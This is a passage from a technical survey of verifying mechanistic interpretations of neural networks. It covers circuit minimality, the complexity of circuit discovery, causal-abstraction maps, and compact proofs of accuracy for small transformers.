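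Some containments between patterns can be checked without a verifier. If one pattern fixes every unit that another fixes, and in the same states, its region lies inside the other's. Comparing patterns this way can miss containments, though. In the running example, "h1 on" lies inside "h2 off" even though the two patterns fix different units.

Many units in these patterns are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove one unit from the pattern at a time and leave it out if the verifier can still prove the claim. On an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, this took 751 verifier calls, reduced the pattern for the digit 0 from 751 units to 480, and raised its coverage of test images from 72% to 99%. Removing units in random groups took 33 calls and gave a pattern of 532 units with 93% coverage. Their definition also accepts patterns that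 work only inside a small box around a reference input. For those patterns, a proof covers fewer inputs than the pattern does. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate patterns, because no verifier could handle the network.

A pattern refers to particular units of one trained network, so it may mean nothing after retraining. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) contrasts such patterns with specifications derived from reference algorithms. These specifications can apply to other networks for the same task, and people can check them against what they know about the task.

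### Thresholds and larger models

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the newer version of the 2019 tool, which also learns rules with numerical thresholds, such as "unit 5 is above 2,202.6". The tool calls Marabou automatically, but it first encloses the data that support a rule in two boxes, one around the inputs and one around the activations. A proof covers only points inside both boxes, and an input that satisfies the rule can lie outside them.

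Their main proved example is a rule for the digit 5, and the proof took 15 seconds. The rule constrains a final layer of ten units, one per digit, which appear to be the network's output scores. It sets a high minimum for the 5 score and a maximum for each of the others, and only the maximum for 9 is above the minimum for 5. The rule therefore nearly restates "the network answers 5", and proving it reveals little about how the network recognizes a 5. A rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier, was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved it against six of the other nine digits and timed out on three.

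They also tried the tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 263,168 activations per image. They learned rules for when CLIP classifies cars and trucks correctly and tested them on new images, without attempting a proof. Both rules were perfect on the training images. On the test images, the rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67%, so the rule did no better than chance. With so many activations and only a few hundred images, a decision tree can easily find a containment that holds in the sample but not on new images.

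### Specifications in terms of concepts

Activation patterns have no names that a person would recognise. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) propose Con_spec, a specification language for claims about concepts expressed in natural language. To give these claims a meaning for a particular vision model, they build a map from the model's internal representations to those of CLIP. They demonstrate the method on a ResNet image classifier trained on the RIVAL-10 dataset.

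The map has the same role as a probe, but one map can serve many concepts without training a separate probe for each. However, using the map requires more assumptions. Suppose someone proves that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger than the concept "ears". The proof concerns scores computed through the map, so it applies to actual wheels only if the map preserves what the classifier represents and CLIP's representation of wheels matches our concept of them.

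Using human labels directly would avoid relying on CLIP. Gopinath and colleagues describe rules whose conclusion is a human-understandable feature instead of a class. But if that feature exists only as labels on a dataset, a verifier can't check the rule for all inputs, because the query has no way to compute the label of an unlabelled image.

### Do learned features nest?

Concepts often nest (every dog is an animal), but two known effects, feature splitting and absorption, can keep the latents of a sparse autoencoder from nesting in the same way.

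In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. If B splits this way, A may no longer lie inside any single part of B, even though it still lies inside their union. Similarly, in the running example, the region y ≥ 1/2 isn't inside h1 ≥ 1/2, but it is inside the union of h1 ≥ 1/2 and h2 ≥ 1/2, because one of the two units is always zero. Stating containment in the union requires adding only an "or", but proving it requires a case split.

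Absorption is worse for containment. Suppose a layer represents an animal other than a dog as (1, 0) and a dog as (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for "dog" describes a dog with two active latents, each equal to 1. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 describes a dog with a single latent equal to √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, but the training loss of a standard sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of its latents, which for a dog is 2 with the first dictionary and about 1.41 with the second. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" latent is off for every dog.

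With that dictionary, "if the dog latent is active, so is the animal latent" fails on every dog, and changing the thresholds won't fix it. Researchers have reported absorption in autoencoders trained on language models, where, for example, a latent for words that start with a given letter stays off for some of those words. The calculation explains why training rewards absorption, but we have to measure how often it happens in a given autoencoder.

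The statement can be repaired by measuring the general feature along a direction instead of through one latent. In this example the first coordinate is 1 for all animals, dogs included, so "if the dog latent is active, the first coordinate is at least 1/2" holds for all of them. Adding an "or", as for splitting, doesn't help, because "if the dog latent is active, the animal latent or the dog latent is active" is true of any network. Listing the dogs as exceptions would leave nothing to prove.

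## What happens when a claim ranges over circuits or interpretations?

Each claim so far was about a circuit or feature that someone had already named. Researchers often want to claim more. The claim that a circuit is faithful covers every input in a domain, but the claim that no smaller circuit is faithful also covers every smaller circuit. The claim that a network implements a certain algorithm means that there is some way to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations.

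### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues compare four notions of minimality on a small network of logic gates. It has two true/false inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is the XOR of six components, which is true when an odd number of them are true:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always false

The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the output is x2. A circuit here is a subset of the six components, and removing a component sets it to false. A circuit is faithful if its output equals x2 on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful.

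| Notion | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | {v1, v6} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | {v1} | 1 |

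Quasi-minimality is so weak that even the whole network qualifies. (Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is locally minimal too, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

A locally minimal circuit can also contain a smaller faithful circuit. In {v1, v2, v3}, removing v2 or v3 alone leaves an uncancelled x1, but removing both leaves v1, which is faithful by itself. The same happens in a ReLU network when two identical units have opposite outgoing weights.

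### How many checks a search needs

The time needed to find a minimal circuit depends on how many circuits the search has to test for faithfulness and how long each test takes. A test may be a single run of the network or a long verifier query.

Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit. It puts the components in some order and looks for a point where removing all the earlier components is harmless but removing the next one as well breaks the circuit. In the order v6, v5, …, v1, it finds that removing v6, v5 and v4 is harmless but also removing v3 breaks the circuit, so it returns {v1, v2, v3} after two checks. In the opposite order, it returns the whole network.

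Greedy search, which produced the certified vision circuits, tries to remove each component once. Repeating this until a full pass removes nothing gives a locally minimal circuit. Extra passes can help because removing one component may make another removable. Suppose two units contribute 1.5 and −1 to the output, and the permitted error is 1. Removing the first unit alone causes an error of 1.5, which is too large, but removing it after the second leaves an error of only 0.5.

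For n components, binary search takes about log2(n) checks, one greedy pass takes n, and repeated passes take up to n(n + 1)/2. Hadad and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters, at roughly 41 seconds per check. At that rate, binary search would take about 5 minutes (7 checks), one greedy pass about 49 minutes (72 checks), and repeated passes up to about 30 hours (2,628 checks).

More passes don't help on the XOR network, because greedy search can remove only v6, whatever order it tries the components in. It stops at five components, although one is enough.

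### When one greedy pass is enough

A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes the circuit unfaithful. The XOR test is not monotonic, because {v1} passes but {v1, v2} fails.

With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component in C but not in C′. When the search tested the circuit without c, that circuit still contained C′, so by monotonicity it would have passed, and the search would have removed c.

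Monotonicity also makes minimality easy to certify, because if removing each component on its own breaks a circuit, removing several together does too. To certify that a 17-unit circuit is subset-minimal, we only need to prove that it is faithful and give 17 counterexamples, one for the removal of each unit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that testing input-robustness and patching-robustness together is monotonic if the patching domain contains the input domain and the reachable activations are "closed under concatenation". The second condition means that if one input produces certain values in one part of the network and another input produces certain values in another part, some single input produces both.

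That second condition rarely holds. In the running example on the whole square, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 both occur, but never together. In a network where each layer determines the next, the condition can hold only if every layer after the first is constant on the domain. The theorem is therefore of little use for most networks with several layers.

A stricter test avoids the problem by letting each component outside the circuit take any value within its interval bounds, independently of the others. When a component is added to the circuit, it takes a value the test already allowed, so adding it can't cause a new failure. But stricter tests tend to give larger circuits.

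### Blocking sets

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary, as {v2, v4} is. To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful.

Suppose a behaviour needs component a and at least one of b and c. The minimal blocking sets are then {a} and {b, c}. A faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest collections that do so are the smallest faithful circuits, which here are {a, b} and {a, c}.

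Their algorithm removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and records which removals break it. A solver then finds the smallest collection that includes something from every recorded set. This is itself an NP-complete problem, but solvers often handle it well. The number of tests can be the larger obstacle, since 34 units have 6,579 subsets of one, two or three units. (The algorithm skips those that contain a known blocking set.)

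An incomplete list of blocking sets is still useful because it gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. The experiments only looked for blocking sets of up to three, and no circuit was smaller than its bound. Some circuits found by greedy search were the same size as the bound, so they are as small as possible if the test is monotonic.

### Which searches are hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many searches of this kind for ReLU networks with true/false outputs. It distinguishes local queries, which concern one input or a finite list, from global queries, which concern all inputs.

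Deciding whether some circuit of at most k neurons gives the right output on one input is NP-complete. The circuit is a short certificate, because a checker only has to run it on that input. If the circuit must be right on all inputs, checking it is itself a verification problem. The problem of finding one then has the form "there is a circuit such that for all inputs", and it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even a verifier that answered every query instantly would probably not make the search for a circuit fast.

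The hardness proof for one input turns a graph into a network. A clique is a group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. To look for a clique of three points, take a network with these neurons:

- one input, set to 1
- one neuron for each point, which copies the input
- one neuron for each line, which is active only if the neurons for both its endpoints are in the circuit
- one output, which is true only if at least three line neurons are active

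The full network outputs "true" if the graph has at least three lines. A circuit of eight neurons can also output "true" only if it contains the input, the output, and the neurons for three points and the three lines between them. Those points and lines form a clique. The construction works for cliques of any size, and finding large cliques is NP-hard.

This network always has four layers, so shallow networks are not easier in general. Asking only for small circuits doesn't help either. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

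| Query | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do at most k neurons suffice for the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some set of at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Do some k neurons include part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
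| Is the output unchanged if we remove any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one list of inputs but not another | Polynomial | Open |

(Π₂ᵖ is the mirror image of Σ₂ᵖ, for claims of the form "for all … there is".)

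The robustness query in the fifth row is manageable if H is small. If H has 20 neurons, there are about a million sets of them to remove, however large the rest of the network is. If the query covers all inputs, the network must also have few input variables.

The table leaves the global quasi-minimal search open, but binary search reduces it to a logarithmic number of verification queries, which may still take a long time.

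Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why circuit discovery has had mixed success. A popular automatic method searches greedily, so it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many superfluous parts and can fail on inputs outside the test set. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that trained networks are among the hard cases.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

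Many explanations are about algorithms. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues use to describe patching, defines when an algorithm describes a network. The algorithm is a small graph of variables, and a map assigns each variable a part of the network's activations. To test the match, one patches a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, using values from the same source input, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

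A variable can correspond to combinations of units' activations as well as to a set of whole units. Distributed alignment search uses an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to turn a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. An intervention applies φ, replaces the variable's coordinates, applies the inverse of φ and continues the run. Researchers usually train φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

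The resulting claim has the form "there is a φ such that, for every base and source, the outputs agree". If someone supplies φ, the rest is an ordinary patching claim. When φ and its inverse consist of finitely many linear pieces, a verifier can treat both as extra layers. The choice of φ also matters because some maps make the claim true without describing the network.

### When the map does the computing

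Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3 = x2, to the running example and give it an outgoing weight of 0. The output is still h1 + h2 = |x1 − x2|. Suppose someone then claims that the hidden layer holds a copy of x1, called n, and that the network computes |n − x2| from it. This is wrong as a description of the mechanism, because h1 and h2 already contain the result of the comparison and the output does not depend on h3.

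Yet the claim passes every intervention test with the map

φ(h1, h2, h3) = (h1 − h2 + h3, h3, min(h1, h2))

On any input, this gives (x1, x2, 0), and n gets the first coordinate. Suppose the base is (0.8, 0.3) and the source is (0.4, 0.9). The base's coordinates are (0.8, 0.3, 0), and replacing the first with the source's value gives (0.4, 0.3, 0). The inverse of φ maps this to h1 = 0.1, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.3, so the network outputs 0.1. The algorithm also outputs |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.1, and the two agree for every other pair of base and source.

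They agree because the inverse map compares n with x2 and writes the result into h1 and h2. No linear φ can do this, however many coordinates n has. The output is a linear function of the hidden layer, so with a linear φ, the patched output is the sum of a number that depends only on the base and a number that depends only on the source. The required output, the distance between the source's x1 and the base's x2, cannot be written as such a sum.

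Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that suitable maps exist for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as token sequences can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's variables in order.
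- The network solves the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The running example without h3 fails the second assumption. The inputs (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.4) produce the same h1 and h2, so no map can recover x1 from h1 and h2. Larger networks usually preserve more information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy this assumption if they compute with exact real numbers.

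Under these assumptions, "some map makes this algorithm fit" is true of every algorithm for the task, so proving it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Here the added expressiveness makes the claim uninformative, whereas nested quantifiers made claims take more computation to check.

### Learned maps on untrained networks

The theorem only shows that maps exist. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn one from limited data or that a learned map works on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on held-out examples.

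Their first task gives a small network four vectors and asks whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, algorithms that compute these equalities fitted worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests where the network uses them. With non-linear maps, they fitted almost perfectly in every layer, and their accuracy exceeded 80% even on randomly initialised networks. But an algorithm that only stores the first vector stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

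The second task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, while those with 31 and 70 million do not. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. For the 410-million-parameter model, the largest non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, while linear maps came close only near the end, when the model could do the task.

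These results are a reason for caution about high intervention accuracy, but the untrained models are easy to exclude because their outputs are wrong without intervention. They therefore don't satisfy Sutter and colleagues' definition of causal abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree. The map for the running example is harder to exclude because that network does compute |x1 − x2|.

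### Several explanations for one network

One response is to restrict the maps. The strictest choice is the identity map, which matches each variable to a set of whole units. Linear maps can also match a variable to directions in activation space. Both restrictions exclude the misleading map above, but they can also miss real mechanisms, because some networks appear to represent features non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

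Restricting the maps doesn't make explanations unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the possible circuits and, for each algorithm they tested, the ways to match its variables to sets of units. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own.

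They also tested two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then joins the results with "and". The other computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", then joins the results with "or". Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 perfect mappings in total.

Some networks are less ambiguous. On inputs of 0 and 1, the original running example also computes XOR, with h1 as "x1 and not x2" and h2 as "x2 and not x1". Its hidden layer can't support the other algorithm, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same hidden values, although "x1 or x2" is false for (0, 0) and true for (1, 1). Larger networks can support more alternative algorithms.

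Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. A proof that one circuit is faithful remains valid if 84 others are faithful too, but it doesn't justify calling that circuit "the" circuit for the behaviour. That would also require that no other circuit is faithful, which is false for this network.

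### Checking each step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that an interpretation should satisfy at every step as well as at the output. Each interpretation pairs an algorithm with two functions, one that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values and one that translates those values back into activations. Some axioms require the translated activations to match the algorithm's values. Others require the network's output to stay the same when activations translated from the algorithm's values replace the real ones. The axioms allow approximate agreement.

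They applied the axioms to a transformer trained on 2-SAT, which is 3SAT with two variables per clause instead of three. They concluded that the model first parses the formula into clauses and then evaluates it under different assignments of true and false. One might not have guessed this from the task alone, since the standard fast algorithms for 2-SAT don't go through assignments. Their evidence that the interpretation satisfies the axioms is experimental, so it is not a proof for all inputs.

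Checking every step excludes interpretations that only get the final answer right, as well as the untrained language models. It doesn't exclude the misleading map for the running example if the translation functions may be arbitrary, because the activations translate exactly into x1 and x2, and translating back gives exactly the activations the network would have had.

Axioms of this kind therefore still need a limit on the translations. A proof language could require the user to write the translation map into the claim and count the map's size toward the size of the explanation. Researchers who train probes have similarly measured the length of the description a probe needs as well as its accuracy. In the running example with h3, the claim that h1 and h2 are the positive and negative parts of x1 − x2 needs only the identity map. The claim that the layer stores x1 for later use needs a map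 that performs the comparison itself, and a reader who sees that map can tell where the computation happens.

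## Can understanding a network's mechanism shorten the proof?

Understanding how a network works can help someone prove a claim that doesn't refer to the mechanism. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method for proving lower bounds on average performance, such as "this network answers at least 95% of these inputs correctly". Such a bound can be stated in a black-box language that can count over a finite set of inputs. The interpretation is used only in the proof, where it lets the prover skip cases.

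### The proof is the run of a program

Each proof combines a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that this number is no higher than the network's accuracy, for every network of the given architecture. Running the program on a particular network's weights then proves a lower bound on its accuracy.

Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) the run needs. They leave out the mathematical argument because it is much shorter than the list of weights.

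Since the argument covers every network, the program can't just return a measured accuracy. If the interpretation behind the program is wrong about a network, the bound may be uselessly low, but it is still true.

At one extreme, a program can return 0 for every network, which takes no work but gives a vacuous bound, meaning one that proves nothing. At the other, it can run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but is usually far too long.

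The interesting programs use an interpretation of the network to avoid some of the computation. They replace the activations that the interpretation doesn't explain with worst-case values, a method Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation".

Checking such a proof means running the program again, so proof length and checking time are the same. Finding the proof takes human research, whereas Marabou generates its certificates automatically.

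### A transformer that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small transformers. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The transformers have one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. A brute-force proof is feasible because there are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

Three parts of the network contribute to the answer:

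- The attention circuit determines how much weight each of the four numbers gets.
- The output circuit determines what each number, once attended to, adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers.
- The direct path lets the last number in the input affect the scores without going through attention.

The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, and softmax exponentiates the scores, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39. The hard inputs have several numbers just below the largest. On (39, 39, 39, 40), for example, 40 gets only about 53% of the weight.

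The copying is slightly unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%.

### Fewer cases, weaker bounds

The first shortcut reduces the number of inputs the program has to check. For example, if the network is right on (5, 5, 40, 12) and on (20, 20, 40, 12), it must also be right on (5, 20, 40, 12).

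To see why, ignore position and pick any wrong answer c. Let d(t) be how much the output circuit favours c over the right answer when it attends to the number t, and let e be the same quantity for the direct path. If s(t) is the attention score of t, the lead of c over the right answer is

the sum of exp(s(t))·(d(t) + e) over the four numbers, divided by the sum of exp(s(t)).

The divisor is positive, so only the first sum determines whether c wins. With the last number fixed, each term in that sum depends on one number, t. Replacing both 5 and 20 with whichever has the larger term can therefore only help c. If c still loses after this replacement, it also loses on the original input.

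So the program only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This gives at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic strategy. It also computes each circuit's contributions once, looks them up afterwards, and assumes the worst order of the numbers. It takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

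The bound is lower than the true accuracy because one failure can disqualify many inputs. If the network is wrong on (39, 39, 40, 12), the program also counts (39, 5, 40, 12) as wrong, although the network may answer it correctly.

The subcubic strategies avoid going through combinations of three numbers at all, and need more of the interpretation to do so:

- Numbers far below the largest get little attention. The program puts them in one group and assumes that each affects the output as badly as the worst of them.
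- The direct path contributes little. The program finds its worst effect over all possible last numbers once, instead of separately for each largest number.
- The table of attention scores, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each attended number, has nearly identical rows. Its main pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. Some variants compute only this pattern and bound the rest.

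Adding the worst cases of separate terms can combine situations that never occur together. Suppose f is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, while g is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, give or take 1 depending on z. The sum f + g is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, only proves that it is at least −1. Gross and colleagues avoid this with the "mean+diff trick". For each y, they add the average of g over z to f, which gives 10 in both cases. They then add the minimum of what remains of g, which is −1, and get the correct bound of 9.

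The table shows average results for the main strategies. The growth column gives the highest power of the vocabulary size v in the amount of computation needed for checking. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the network fully, assuming the interpretation is right. Brute force leaves 2^30 values, 64 scores for each of the 2^24 inputs.

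| Strategy | Growth | FLOPs | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³ | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Subcubic | v² | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Subcubic without mean+diff | v² | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Main attention pattern only | v² | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| The same, with cheaper error bounds | v² | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

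Counting all variants, there were 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic strategy and 100 subcubic ones.

The cubic strategy is already a large improvement. The subcubic ones save at most another factor of 16 at this size, and their bounds are weaker by at least 25 percentage points. They would be more worthwhile with a larger vocabulary.

The reduction in computation also grows with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer lists or a larger vocabulary. For lists of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, which they estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic strategy took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

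### Does a better interpretation give a better proof?

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and left fewer dimensions unexplained. So across all the strategies, using more understanding goes with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The strategies that use more understanding also skip more computation, and each simplification loses some information about the network.

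A fairer test compares networks under the same strategy. The claim that attention follows a single pattern is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the bounds were tighter for the networks where it was more accurate.

The effect is modest, though. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this measure of fit explained 41% of the variation in the bounds. The fitted line predicts that a network with a fit one standard deviation above average has a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher, relative to its true accuracy. On the longer lists, the measure explained between 22% and 42% of the variation.

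### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A network's weights contain the pattern the interpretation describes and many small deviations from it. These deviations may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to show that they do.

Suppose four 100-by-100 matrices contain only noise, with every entry either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. An entry of the product of two of them is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. If all the terms had the same sign, the entry would be 1. With random signs they largely cancel, and its typical size is 0.1. Multiplying by further matrices leaves the typical size at 0.1, but each multiplication makes the worst case ten times larger:

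| Matrices multiplied | Typical entry | Worst case, knowing only the size of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 |

A program could find the true size by multiplying the matrices, but this is the computation the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

Gross and colleagues studied Max-of-K transformers, whose attention circuit is a product of four matrices. Approximating the finished product by its main pattern causes a small error. Approximating each matrix separately, and assuming the errors combine in the worst way, gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too large and makes the accuracy bound vacuous. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give figures for one product of four matrices. The largest difference between two entries in the same row is about 1.8, while two methods that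 need less computation give bounds of 5.7 and 97.

One possible remedy is to fine-tune the network to suppress the noise, so that people can prove things about it. Jason Gross described projects that do this in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists a forthcoming paper on the approach by Jaburi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. A proof obtained this way covers only the fine-tuned network, so it is useful if people are willing to deploy that network instead of the original.

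### Networks that multiply permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival interpretations of networks with one hidden layer. Each network reads two permutations of five objects and should output the result of combining them. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

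One of two earlier explanations of such networks, the coset explanation, is that each hidden unit responds the same way to all the permutations in certain groups. Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure. The hidden units form sets, and each unit in a set corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small symmetric arrangement, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Changing the inputs only shuffles these vectors, so a set with a unit for every pair favours the right answer by the same amount on every input.

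Their program takes the interpretation as a separate input, in the form of a label for each hidden unit, and its bound must be valid even if the labels are wrong. It works as follows:

1. It uses the labels to build an idealized network that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads the others in the idealized network. Because of the symmetry, one run is enough.
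3. For each input, it bounds how much the real network could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the inputs on which some of the lead must remain. If the lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network's answer must be right.

On 100 networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, while brute force took 2.20 seconds. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For most of the others it was close to 0%, so the overall average was only 50.4%. A program based on the coset explanation gave vacuous bounds for every network.

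Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit their interpretation. In some, for example, certain pairs of vectors had no unit, so the symmetry argument fails. Among the 55 networks without such a defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

Intervention experiments were less able to detect a wrong explanation here. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the coset explanation, but on a network for which it can't be true. The results again favored the coset explanation.

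### A feed-forward layer that approximates an integral

The Max-of-K transformers have no feed-forward layer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the feed-forward layer of transformers that add two numbers modulo 59.

These networks represent numbers as angles. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k (a multiple of 2π/59), Yip and colleagues noticed that the layer's output resembles this integral over φ from −π to π:

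∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The layer has 512 hidden units, and each acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve.

This interpretation gives an error bound that is quick to compute. After Yip and colleagues set aside a part of ReLU that is easy to handle separately, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2. The curve can therefore differ from the height of a rectangle by at most twice the distance from the point where the unit samples it. Adding up these errors takes one pass over the units, whatever the inputs are, while brute force checks all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

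| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in neighbouring ones. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to prove this with little computation, so their bounds are about 11 to 16 times too large. They count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, but a bound that allows an error of up to 70% in one component is too loose to show that the network adds correctly.

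In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, every unit's input had the same main frequency as its output, as the interpretation requires. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of those frequencies. For that 82%, the median error bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method.

### Generating the proof from learned features

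In all these studies, people worked out the interpretation and wrote a program for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate the proof automatically from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which one set of latents reconstructs the activations of many layers.

The proof replaces the activations in each layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction and keeps track of the error:

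error after a layer ≤ K·(error before it) + new error from that layer

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer has a K of 3 and adds a new error of 0.01, the error bound after ten layers is about 295. The bounds are vacuous for full language models and non-vacuous only within a single feed-forward layer.

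Much of the new error arises because several features feed into the same hidden unit, and ReLU makes their effects depend on one another. The simplest version of the proof keeps the feature that contributes most to each unit and treats the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders trained on a small story-writing model, that feature accounted for only 30% of the total contribution. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised its share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, or to 80% with about 20% higher reconstruction loss. This penalty makes the features easier to reason about, but it has not yet led to a useful bound for a whole language model.

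### Is a short proof an explanation?

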